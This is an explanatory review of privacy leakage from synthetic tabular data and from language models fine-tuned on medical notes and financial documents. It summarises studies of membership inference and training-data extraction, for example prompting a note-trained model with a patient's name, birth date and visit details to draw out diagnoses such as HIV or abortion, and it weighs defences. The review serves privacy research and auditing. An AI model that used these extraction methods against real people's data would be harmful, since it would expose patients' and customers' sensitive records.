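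The check also doesn't account for how much synthetic data a company releases. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026) found that black-box attacks were more successful when the model produced more rows for the same training data. The distance measure barely changed, probably because extra rows from the same model are, on average, no closer to the training data.

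Companies keep using the check partly because it saves time. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that refreshes billions of records every week. Training many shadow models before each release would take so long that the data would lose value.

A weak attack that fails can give the same false reassurance as a distance check. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) made synthetic versions of behavioural health data, including data from wearable rings. It tested them by attacking eight easily identifiable records, looking for close matches, and the attack did about as well as chance. Differential privacy also protected these data, so their safety did not depend on the test alone. Without that protection, a failed attack is little evidence of what a stronger attack would find. *CoRTeC* (2026) acknowledges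 this limit in its own tests.

### How often the attacker would be right

As in the earlier example of a city's residents, the share of accusations that are correct depends on how many of the candidates are members:

share correct = (m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

where m is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. In the contest m was one half. Out of 200 candidates, the winning white-box attack would correctly flag 46 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 10 of the 100 non-members, so 82% of its accusations would be correct.

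Suppose that only one candidate in a hundred is a member. Out of 10,000 candidates, the attack would flag 46 of the 100 members but also 990 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 4% of the flagged candidates would be members. The table compares this result with the black-box winner and with Mahyar and colleagues' white-box attack on TabDDPM at a stricter threshold.

| Attack | Correct if half are members | Correct if 1 in 100 is a member |
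|---|---|---|
| White-box winner: 46% of members, 10% false positives | 82% | 4% |
| Black-box winner: 25% of members, 10% false positives | 71% | 2% |
| Stricter threshold: 26.6% of members, 1% false positives | 96% | 21% |

An attacker who somehow had the Czech bank's full list of transactions would face odds close to those in the last column, since a sample of 20,000 is about 2% of the list. The white-box attack would be right about 8% of the time. That is too low to prove anything about a particular customer, but it could help someone who needs only a better list of targets. For example, if a bank had built its synthetic data from customers in debt counselling, a loan shark could use the attack to raise the share of such customers on a mailing list from 1% to 4%.

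The stricter threshold is more worrying because the attack still finds over a quarter of the members, and about one in five of its positive results is correct even when members are rare. But Mahyar and colleagues tested only 100 non-members per model, so a false positive rate of 1% means one mistake per model, and the true rate could easily be higher or lower.

These figures also treat each transaction separately, while an attacker may know several from the same customer. Suppose a bank selected one customer in a hundred and trained its model on all of their transactions. If the white-box attack flagged all three transactions an attacker knew about, the chance that the customer was in the data would rise from 1% to about 50%, assuming the attack's errors were independent. They probably would not be, because one person's payments tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower.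 However, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) finds that attacks on single tables underestimate the risk to people whose data are spread over several linked tables.

### Attackers with less help

The contest gave attackers ready-made shadow models with the right settings, trained on data from the same bank. Zamanlooy and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. They attacked ClavaDDPM, the model from the linked-table tracks, using the Czech transactions and a second dataset of about 100,000 records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals.

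In the white-box tests, the winning attack found less than three percentage points fewer members with a single shadow model than with the full set. The black-box version was only slightly weaker when the attacker's data came from different accounts or a later period, or even when random values replaced half of the columns. However, the attack became noticeably weaker when the attacker trained the shadow models far too briefly, and on the hospital data its performance collapsed when the shadow models were too small.

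More training data reduced the risk most clearly. Attack success fell sharply as the training set grew, for both datasets and both types of model in the study. This is the main reason not to apply the MIDST scores to a large bank, which could train on millions of transactions instead of 20,000. A hospital that wants to share data on a few thousand patients with one disease is much closer to the contest's conditions. Shorter training and smaller models also reduced leakage, so developers can partly control it.

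Linked tables may increase the risk, although attackers in the contest did worse with the extra tables. The organisers had expected them to do better and could not explain the result. Mahyar and colleagues designed an attack for someone who has linked tables for other customers but only a single transaction for the target. By comparing shadow models trained with and without the linked data, the attacker learns to estimate the stronger signal from linked tables using the weaker one from a single table. On the Czech data, this raised the share of TabDDPM's members found from 38.8% to 57.2%, again at a false positive rate of 10%.

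Ward goes further and assumes the attacker knows nothing about the generator. The attacker has only the synthetic data and some real records from the same population, and tests whether adding the target's record to the real ones makes the nearby synthetic rows easier to explain. Across 35 datasets and nine types of generator, this attack ranked first more than twice as often as any other. But it was usually weak, and even its 100 best runs had a median AUROC of only 0.594.

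The exception was a newer kind of generator that uses a language model to write each row as text. Such a model can memorise long strings of digits, such as an exact account balance. Ward's attack on these generators counts the character changes needed to turn the target's digits into those of the nearest synthetic row. On some generators, it distinguished records in the training data from other records almost perfectly.

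### Synthetic text

Hospitals keep much of their patient information in written notes, and synthetic versions of these notes can also leak what the originals contained. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), an attacker who sees only the synthetic text can learn about the original from the frequencies of short word sequences. Auditors often test for such leaks by planting an odd sentence in the training data, but generators seldom reproduce such sentences. A sentence with an ordinary beginning and an improbable ending makes a better test.

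In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hospital could rewrite its records with one language model before training another on them. They started with 5,000 simulated patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib" and repeated up to 64 times. They then measured how strongly the trained model associated each drug with its patient.

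De-identification gave little protection, because the drug name was not an identifier and stayed in the record. Asking for a plain paraphrase helped somewhat. Telling the rewriting model to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional one gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. Leakage then stayed low even for drugs with 64 copies, and the trained model predicted unseen records almost as well as one trained on the originals. Differentially private training also prevented most of the leakage but reduced the model's usefulness more.

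The test suited this method well because the secrets were invented words, which could be removed without losing medical information. In a real record, the rare detail may be the most important medical fact. In the paper's example, the rewriting model replaced "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false connections between drugs and diseases. The study measured usefulness by scoring how well the model predicted the text of other simulated records, and these scores were not designed to detect such errors.

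## Language models trained on patient records

Developers adapt general language models to medicine by training them further on medical text. This is called continued pretraining when it uses a large body of medical text, and fine-tuning when it uses examples of a narrow task. The extra training helps. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a general model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. The share of patients whose first suggested diagnosis was correct rose from 48.6% to 54.8%.

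A language model trained on patient records can reveal a patient's medical history to someone who knows only what an appointment reminder shows. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States. When they gave it a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of its outputs contained text copied from that patient's notes. It also revealed many patients' abortions and HIV infections. When they gave it only public facts about a patient, it revealed almost nothing.

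### Continuing a patient's note

Training a language model on patient notes raises the probability it gives to the actual next token, a word or piece of a word, at each point in a note. The notes from these practices begin with details of the visit, followed by the chief complaint, a short statement of why the patient came, and the history of present illness, an account of how the problem developed. Training therefore teaches the model what tends to follow a particular patient's name and visit date. An attacker can type in those details and let the model write the rest of the note.

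Ronaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with nine billion parameters, on the notes, going through them three times. They left names and other identifiers in the notes. They included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV), because a leak would do these people the most harm.

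The team then imagined six attackers who knew progressively more about a patient. The table shows how well each attacker could tell patients with a diagnosis from patients without it, based on the model's output. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV | Average of all six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | Acquaintances, readers of social media | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
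| The same facts and the name | The same people | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same facts, the name and some medications | Pharmacists, carers, relatives | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor, practice | Billing staff, household members, anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| The appointment details and the chief complaint | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
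| The appointment details, the complaint and the history of present illness | Someone with more of a leaked note | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

To avoid revealing the diagnosis in the prompts, the team removed drugs that treat it from the medication lists. For the last two attackers, the team excluded patients whose complaint or history mentioned the diagnosis.

Copying followed a similar pattern. Text counted as copied if at least 30 tokens in a row matched the patient's own notes. On average, copied text made up 4.8% of an output when the attacker had only public facts and 85.6% when the attacker had most of a note's opening. The largest increase came with the appointment details. These described only the latest visit, but outputs with copied text drew on 2.8 different notes on average, so a single appointment reminder could expose records from several visits.

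The format of the prompts may explain part of the jump. The prompts with appointment details looked like the start of a real note, while the weaker attackers' prompts listed some facts and ended with the words "patient note:". A model probably reproduces more of its training text when the prompt resembles that text. An attacker who knew a patient's name, birth date and doctor could also try many visit dates, but the study did not test how well this would work.

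### Separating memory from guesswork

A model can name the right diagnosis without having memorised anything about the patient. Anxiety is common, for example, so a model that mentions it in most notes will often be right. To measure this, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis, in four groups of 100:

- patients in the training data who had the diagnosis
- patients in the training data who did not have it
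- patients outside the training data who had it
- patients outside the training data who did not have it

Patients in the training data were matched with patients outside it by age, sex and number of notes. If the model only guesses from the prompt, it should do equally well on both groups.

With public facts, the average AUROC was the same for patients inside and outside the training data. Adding the name or the medications raised it by only about 0.02 more for patients in the training data. With the appointment details, the AUROC was higher for patients in the training data by 0.22 on average, 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. For patients outside the training data, the model's statements about HIV were no better than chance, so almost everything it revealed about HIV came from training on the patients' notes.

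The AUROC figures leave out every output that didn't mention the diagnosis. The team tested the model on 200 patients from its training data for each diagnosis, but only 76 counted towards the abortion score and 62 towards the HIV score. The published rates imply that the model revealed an abortion for about 58 of some 100 patients who had had one, and wrongly attributed one to a single patient. It revealed HIV for about 31 of some 90 infected patients and did not wrongly attribute it to anyone. An attacker would learn nothing about many patients, but could usually believe a positive answer.

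How reliable a positive result from the attack is depends on how common the condition is. About half of the tested patients had the diagnosis in question, while only 1% of patients in the full training data had HIV. The attack made no errors on about 110 uninfected patients, but a test that small can't rule out a true error rate of up to roughly 3%. At that rate, someone who tried the attack on 10,000 patients, 100 of them infected, would correctly identify about 34 and wrongly label about 300 as infected. False positives matter less for an attacker who already suspects a particular person, such as a partner who has found a clinic's reminder.

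The scoring also needed correction. The team used another language model, GPT-5, to classify whether each output disclosed the diagnosis. A human reviewer checked 300 outputs and rejected 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive classifications, mostly ones based only on symptoms. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive classifications based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The published results include these corrections, but an automated audit without human checks would have greatly overstated the leakage.

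The training method probably made the attack easier. The model's error on notes from other patients was lowest after the first pass through the data and rose during the next two, a sign of overfitting. The team tested the model after the third pass, so a developer who stopped after the first might see less leakage. The earlier experiment with a social security number showed that stopping early does not necessarily eliminate it.

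The team also tested the model without the further training that turns a text generator into a chat assistant. That training might stop the model from continuing a note word for word, or make it more likely to answer a direct question about a patient, but it may not remove what the model has memorised. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the medical model Meditron-7B on exam questions and compared the passages it reproduced before and after. Between 62% and 87% of the passages from its collection of clinical guidelines were the same, depending on prompt length. These were published guidelines, though, and the result might differ for memorised patient notes.

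### Template text and copied notes

Much of the text in a medical note contains little information about the patient. A doctor may click a button that inserts "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" and a dozen similar phrases. In the family-practice experiment, 36% of the memorised tokens in outputs prompted with appointment details were template text like this. In the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body, the share was about 87.5%. About 45% of the memorised passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

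Counting copied words therefore overstates the harm. But wording that many patients share, such as "major depressive disorder, single episode", can still reveal a diagnosis when the model attaches it to the right name. A line may also be unique to one patient and reveal nothing of interest, such as one giving the exact minute when a doctor last reviewed an allergy list. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore measured copied text and disclosed diagnoses separately.

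Template text also complicates the results of Li and colleagues, who gave models the opening of a real record and checked whether they reproduced what came next. After fine-tuning on the Yale records, a general model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens for 2.3% of records when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and for 28.2% when it was 500 tokens long. Without fine-tuning, the same model did so for 7.2% of records with the longer prompt, presumably because some medical phrasing is easy to predict. The difference of 21 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of fine-tuning than the full 28.2%.

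The study's clearest result for continued pretraining concerns Me-LLaMA, a published model whose training data included MIMIC-III, a widely used research collection of de-identified hospital records. Given a 50-token prompt, Me-LLaMA reproduced a 30-token passage in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general model it was built from. A long match does not show that the passage was private, but such a large difference is hard to explain without memorisation.

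Doctors often start a new note by copying parts of the previous one, a practice called copy-forward. This repetition also increases the danger to individual patients. Suppose a doctor records a patient's abortion in 2019 and every later note repeats the sentence. The average patient in the family-practice data had 14 notes, and the model was trained on them three times, so that sentence could appear 42 times during training.

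Of the memorised passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably increases memorisation of sensitive content. The earlier experiments with duplicated text make this plausible, but the percentage alone does not prove it. If 37.5% of the passages that the model did not memorise were also repeated, copying would have made no difference. A direct test would be to train one model on the full notes and another on notes with each patient's repeated passages removed.

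### Why earlier attacks found so little

A similar experiment five years earlier gave a much more reassuring result. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely publish a model trained on notes that still contained names. They replaced the names removed from MIMIC-III with invented ones and trained BERT on the notes. BERT fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing a text, so they gave it sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with [blank]" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted.

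With the diagnoses from hospital billing codes, the standard model scored an AUROC of 0.61, better than chance but well below the 0.93 from ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name. The team then made the attack easier by adding the patient's name to every sentence of the notes before training, but the score barely changed. Even a model trained only on sentences that paired names with conditions scored 0.78 on conditions extracted from the notes, still below the 0.93 for ranking by frequency.

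Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might work, so their experiment did not show that clinical language models are safe. Their own text-generating attack gave mixed results. The later models differ in ways that help an attacker. A model that continues text can produce a whole passage from its opening, while BERT only ranks candidates for a blank. The family-practice model also has about 80 times as many parameters as the standard version of BERT, and larger models tend to memorise more.

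The two attacks also used different prompts. The test sentence in the 2021 attack by Lehman and colleagues did not resemble the way doctors write, while the appointment details in the newer attack matched the actual opening of a note. Patients' names appeared in only about 10% of the MIMIC-III notes used in the 2021 study, but this cannot fully explain the failure, because adding names to every sentence did not make the attack succeed. The type and size of the model and a prompt in the right format probably matter more, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

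Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tried membership inference on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2, an early model that continues text. They measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so an attack that flagged 57% of members and 50% of non-members would score 7%. The highest leakage they found for single snippets of text was about 7%, from GPT-2 with white-box access. DistilBERT usually leaked least.

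Leakage rose when the attacker averaged the model's errors over all of a patient's notes, and it tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diseases. Both results are similar to the findings for diagnostic models. Jagannatha and colleagues also noted that copied and standard text can hide leakage in a membership test. If nearly identical paragraphs appear in notes inside and outside the training data, an attacker cannot use the model's error on them to tell which notes it was trained on.

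Some newer models still look fairly resistant. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a published model that answers questions about patients' hospital records. They used the model's loss on each answer to infer membership for 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that its developers had held back. The AUROC was 0.54. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 1.46% of members, so it would flag 146 members and 100 non-members.

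The attack did just as well after ChatGPT reworded the questions and answers but kept the medical facts and numbers. An attacker would therefore need to know the facts in a training example, but not its exact wording. Attacks that used only the least probable tokens in an answer did little better, with a best AUROC of 0.55.

These numbers are a minimum for what Llemr leaks. Nemecek and colleagues describe their study as work in progress. Their attacks applied one threshold to every record and used no shadow models, so a stronger attack might still identify some patients. The researchers also did not test whether a prompt could make the model reproduce part of a record.

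### Models trained on medical codes

Not every model of patient records learns from sentences. Hospitals also store a patient's history as a sequence of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, with markers for the time between them. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, led by Sana Tonekaboni, examined EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in such a sequence. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified successor to MIMIC-III. The team devised six tests, all for an attacker with black-box access:

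1. **Trajectory.** The attacker enters part of a patient's history and compares the predicted codes with the real ones. More information produced closer predictions, but the closest matches consisted of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.
2. **Sensitive diagnoses.** The attacker removes every code directly related to an infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness and checks whether the model predicts it anyway.
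3. **Probing.** The attacker trains a second model to find sensitive diagnoses in the embedding, the list of numbers with which the first model represents a patient. AUROCs stayed close to 0.5.
4. **Membership.** The attacker tries to tell training records from others. On 10,000 records, the scores did not differ significantly.
5. **Perturbation.** The attacker changes a personal detail, such as age, and checks whether a sensitive prediction disappears. If it does, the model may have memorised one person.
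6. **Subgroups.** The attacker repeats the tests on people who are easier to identify, such as patients over 85 or those with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the training data.

The second test came closest to showing a leak. The team flagged a patient when more than 30% of the model's simulated histories for that patient contained a sensitive diagnosis. When the model was given only a patient's age, the team flagged no one. When it was given the first 50 codes of the record, the AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. For mental illness, 72% of the flags in this case were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such an illness.

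A model can predict a diagnosis accurately without leaking patient data. In one case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated histories. The team treated the second case as suspicious because the prompt contained so little to support the prediction.

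The perturbation test is meant for such cases. In a toy model built to memorise one pattern, changing a single digit of the input cut the rare output from 100% of simulations to about 2.5%, so the test can detect obvious memorisation. In the team's examples from EHRMamba2, predictions stayed similar for patients of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned general patterns. However, age was the only demographic fact the model used, so the team had few personal details to change. Comparing matched patients inside and outside the training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues later did, is a clearer test of memorisation.

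The subgroup test flagged two rare codes, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode. Each code already indicates the kind of diagnosis the test was meant to detect, so they are weak evidence of memorisation. The tests on patients over 85 found no leak.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is very little risk if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of a patient's record would have little reason to attack a model for more. On this view, an audit should compare what an attacker learns with what the attacker already had to know.

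As with diagnostic models, the argument is weaker when the attacker has only part of a record, such as a stolen file of blood tests. Breaches of health data are common. MIT News reports that the US health department had recorded 747 breaches in the previous 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. A model that linked the stolen tests to a memorised psychiatric diagnosis would harm the patient. EHRMamba2 showed no clear sign of doing so, and memorisation gave attackers almost no help with the medication lists in the family-practice experiment either.

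The family-practice model, though, fails badly by Ghassemi's standard. The most useful information for the attacker was which doctor the patient had last seen and when, and this contains no medical facts. Ghassemi and Tonekaboni also co-wrote that study. The two results are compatible because one model learned from codes without names and the other from full notes with the identifiers left in.

### How far de-identification helps

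*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes two ways to de-identify records under US health privacy rules. Under the Safe Harbor method, an institution removes 18 listed kinds of information, including names and most dates. Under Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal, whatever method the institution used. After either method, the health privacy rules no longer restrict the data, although ethical rules, contracts or other laws may.

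Removing names, birth dates and visit dates from the training notes should make the attack on the family-practice model much less effective. The prompt consisted largely of those details, and the model could not have learned to connect them with a diagnosis if they had never appeared in the notes. Ronaghi and colleagues did not repeat their experiment on de-identified notes, so nobody knows how much leakage would remain.

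De-identification software also makes mistakes. In the Yale experiment, the fine-tuned model's outputs for 10,000 training records contained 3,192 identifiers that matched the patients' records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues had left the identifiers in the training data and used a detection program to find them in the outputs. When they read 200 of the outputs, they found 30 more that the program had missed, but 23 of these were mentions of the patient's sex, which is not on the Safe Harbor list. The others were five dates or ages and two locations.

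The human annotations used to grade de-identification software may be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that language models with instructions tailored to an institution can find identifiers missing from these annotations. A program could therefore get a perfect score and still leave names in the notes. If a missed name is in a passage that doctors copy from one note to the next, it may survive in many notes.

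Model outputs can also reveal sensitive facts that are not on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. The 200 Yale outputs contained 98 other details that the researchers considered sensitive, such as histories of substance abuse, unusual treatments and remarks about relatives. *Paradox of De-identification*, a 2026 critique of Safe Harbor by Jiang, Liu, Cho and Oermann, is among the work Ronaghi and colleagues cite as showing that occupation, place, family relationships and a long medical history can expose sensitive facts after the explicit identifiers are removed. For example, if a note describes a beekeeper who has triplets and whose brother died in a mining accident, a neighbour would recognise the patient and might prompt the model with those facts.

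It is uncertain whether that prompt would work. In the family-practice experiment, attackers who knew a patient's occupation and number of children did no better than chance. However, most of those patients probably had ordinary jobs and families, and the model could have memorised a few with unusual circumstances without much effect on the average result. A test on de-identified notes would need to look specifically for such patients. It would also need to compare demographic groups, because de-identification software works better for some than for others.

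Removing more text is only a partial solution because it can damage the record. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that when language models de-identify records, a wrong removal or replacement may change clinically important facts. For instance, deleting every mention of family from a woman's record would remove the fact that her mother had breast cancer, which affects the daughter's care.

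Hospitals can also limit who uses the model. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to complete training before they can see even de-identified records such as MIMIC, while anyone can typically download a model trained on them. Setting the same requirement for the model would not remove anything it had memorised, but it would prevent access by most of the people who might otherwise see another patient's information, such as an appointment reminder.

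## Language models trained on financial documents

A bank might fine-tune a language model to sort incoming post, answer complaints or summarise loan applications. These documents contain names, addresses and account numbers, which a model can memorise even when its task does not require them. No published study appears to have attacked a language model that a bank trained on its own customers' documents. The evidence comes instead from synthetic financial documents, invented job applications, an energy company's email and public chatbots.

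The closest substitute for a test on real financial documents is *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, January 2026), which trained a small model to classify synthetic financial documents and then tried to extract the personal details in them. The attack recovered 10,473 details, but it also recovered 9,589 from the same model before any training on the documents, so most of the apparent leak was probably guesswork.

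### Details the task did not need

The documents came from GretelAI-Financial, a public synthetic dataset in seven languages. After filtering, 27,636 documents remained for training, each labelled with one of 52 types, such as insurance policy, audit report or loan application. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was fine-tuned to classify documents by type, so personal details appeared in the input but never in the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 87%.

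The attack requires part of a training document, such as a leaked copy with the personal details blacked out. The attacker enters the 50 tokens just before a missing detail, and the model generates up to 25 more. Szep and colleagues counted a leak if the output contained the exact detail, ignoring small differences in formatting.

| Detail | Recovered before fine-tuning | Recovered after fine-tuning | Change |
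|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 3,402 | 3,601 | +6% |
| Company names | 3,092 | 2,892 | −6% |
| Email addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 | +24% |
| Postal addresses | 577 | 990 | +72% |
| Everything else | 342 | 295 | −14% |
| Total | 9,589 | 10,473 | +9% |

The paper says that fine-tuning increased leakage for every type of detail in this dataset, but its counts fell for company names and for the last group, which would include card and account numbers. The model could easily get some details right before fine-tuning, because the dataset reuses obvious values such as "John Doe" and a name may already appear earlier in the 50 tokens, where the model can copy it.

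The net increase of 884 details could also understate memorisation, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at guessing some details while it memorises others. The published counts include no comparison of training documents with similar ones left out of training.

### Measuring memorisation with planted numbers

In *The Secret Sharer*, their study of the planted social security number, Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by also planting random numbers, which nobody could guess. They checked how the trained model ranked the planted number among all the numbers that could have stood in its place. They called the result exposure:

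exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model gives the planted number a higher probability than any other, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 29.9, the maximum. If 999 other numbers rank higher, the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. A number in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, so the model doesn't help an attacker find it. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

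In one test, the model ranked the planted number first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. The team needed only about 100,000 queries to find the number, rather than trying all billion possibilities, because they built it digit by digit and followed the most probable beginnings first.

They also looked for real secrets in the email of Enron, an energy company whose messages a US regulator released during an investigation. They trained a separate small model on the messages of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. They recovered three of the ten numbers within hours, including two card numbers and one social security number. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the format of the numbers and could see the model's probabilities. They also trained each model on only a few megabytes of one person's writing,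 so a single model for the whole company might have revealed less.

A test on Google's Smart Compose was more reassuring. This commercial product suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, and it was trained on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in a training set of over a billion word sequences. Phrases planted very rarely had no measurable effect, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low to extract. A bank that trains one model on all its customers' messages would be closer to this case than to the Enron case. But current language models have billions of parameters, compared with only millions in Smart Compose, and may go through a small fine-tuning set many times.

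### What makes fine-tuning memorise more

Planted secrets show how a model treats random text, but a bank also needs to know about the real details in its documents. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, published in September, used a second model for this. They split the training documents into random halves, trained one model on each half with the same settings, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token of a sensitive detail:

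advantage = ln(probability from the model trained on the document) − ln(probability from the other model)

Suppose the first model gives the next token of a customer's address a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.02. The advantage is ln(0.50/0.02) = ln 25 ≈ 3.2. If both models give it 0.50, the advantage is zero, because other documents were enough to predict the token. The method resembles the shadow-model attacks on diagnostic models but needs two models instead of hundreds.

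The team tested clinical cases, student essays containing names and contact details, and invented job applications consisting of emails, interview notes and forms. The job applications are probably the closest to a loan file. The models were trained on whole applications, but in the memorisation test they were given only the applicant's name and application number, so they had to produce the phone number or address from memory.

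As training continued, memorisation kept rising even after the model's error on new documents had reached its lowest point, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes through the data. Stopping training at that point of lowest error prevented much of the memorisation in the job applications but less in the essays, where it rose from the start. An essay's text largely determines when the average error stops falling, even though it does not help to predict the author's phone number.

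Rare secrets were the most exposed. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training records included a question about the applicant's "favourite number", and the answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. A model trained on those 20 records alone stopped improving after one pass through the data. When the model was trained on all 2,000 records, the ordinary ones kept its average error falling for about ten passes, and it memorised the 20 numbers more strongly. An attacker could then recover the exact number two to seven times as often, depending on model size. A bank could create the same conditions by training a model on routine letters in which a few customers had written their card PINs.

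Models memorised less when they could work out the answer. In one experiment, a number computed from other facts in the application replaced the contact details. When the rule for computing it was simple, the model learned the rule and memorised very little, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised the numbers. After 150 passes, the two larger models could reproduce up to 15–20% of these numbers from the applicant's name and application number. Account numbers are much like the numbers produced by the harder rules, because a language model cannot work them out either.

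Memorisation was also stronger in models trained on fewer documents or with a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The learning rate had this effect even among models that fitted their training data equally well, and the team could not explain why.

Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation when training stopped at the best point, but larger models memorised more when training continued past it. Szep and colleagues also found that larger models produced more personal details even before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning did not consistently increase that number for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A bank therefore cannot judge the risk from a model's size alone.

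Szep and colleagues also found that repetition mattered less than earlier studies suggest. In a set of hospital letters, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack recovered it. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was raised about tenfold. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. In the financial documents, the attack worked better in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, typically by two to four percentage points.

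### Defences for fine-tuned models

Szep and colleagues compared four defences on the financial documents. Two work during fine-tuning:

- **Differential privacy** has a setting called the privacy budget (ε). A smaller budget means stronger protection.
- **Regularisation** alternates ordinary training with steps that lower the probability of listed personal details.

The other two are further training after fine-tuning:

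- **Unlearning** also lowers the probability of listed details. The team used a list of 17,692 names.
- **Preference training** shows the model pairs of passages, one with personal details and one with the details masked, and rewards it for favouring the masked version.

| Method | Accuracy | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12% | 9,589 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87% | 10,473 |
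| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 75% | 10,001 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 66% | 9,448 |
| Unlearning | 77% | 9,889 |
| Preference training | 79% | 7,666 |

Differential privacy can only limit what the model learns from these documents, so the relevant comparison is with the model before fine-tuning rather than with zero. The stricter setting removed the whole increase from fine-tuning but lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while the looser one removed about half and lowered accuracy by 12 points. Both settings protected each document separately. If a customer appears in 40 letters, the model can still learn the name from all of them together, so a bank would have to apply the limit to each customer's documents as a group.

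Regularisation kept accuracy at 81% but only reduced the number of recovered names from 3,601 to 3,297. The result for unlearning is unclear because the paper gives two figures for recovered names, 2,717 in its main comparison and 4,031 in its breakdown by type. If the higher figure is right, unlearning made names easier to extract. The test also used different names from those on the unlearning list, so it measured whether the model leaked fewer names in general, not whether a bank could make a model forget a particular customer.

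Preference training had the lowest count, well below the untrained model's. It must therefore have suppressed guesses as well as memorised details, and it may not have erased anything. On the hospital letters, its advantage almost disappeared when the attacker reworded the request. This shows that the suppression was easy to get around, but the matches are not evidence of memorisation, because the untrained model produced about as many matching names in response to the same request.

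The best method also depended on the model. On the hospital letters, differential privacy reduced leakage most consistently for the one-billion-parameter model, while preference training worked much better for the eight-billion-parameter model.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no list of sensitive details. They first train a reference model on half of the documents. While training the final model on the other half, they add a penalty whenever its advantage on a token exceeds a threshold:

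loss = −ln(probability of the correct token) + w × max(0, advantage − threshold)

With a weight w of 1, training stops raising a token's probability once the token's advantage passes the threshold. A larger w pushes the probability back down. Patterns that both halves share are mostly unaffected, because the reference model has learned them too.

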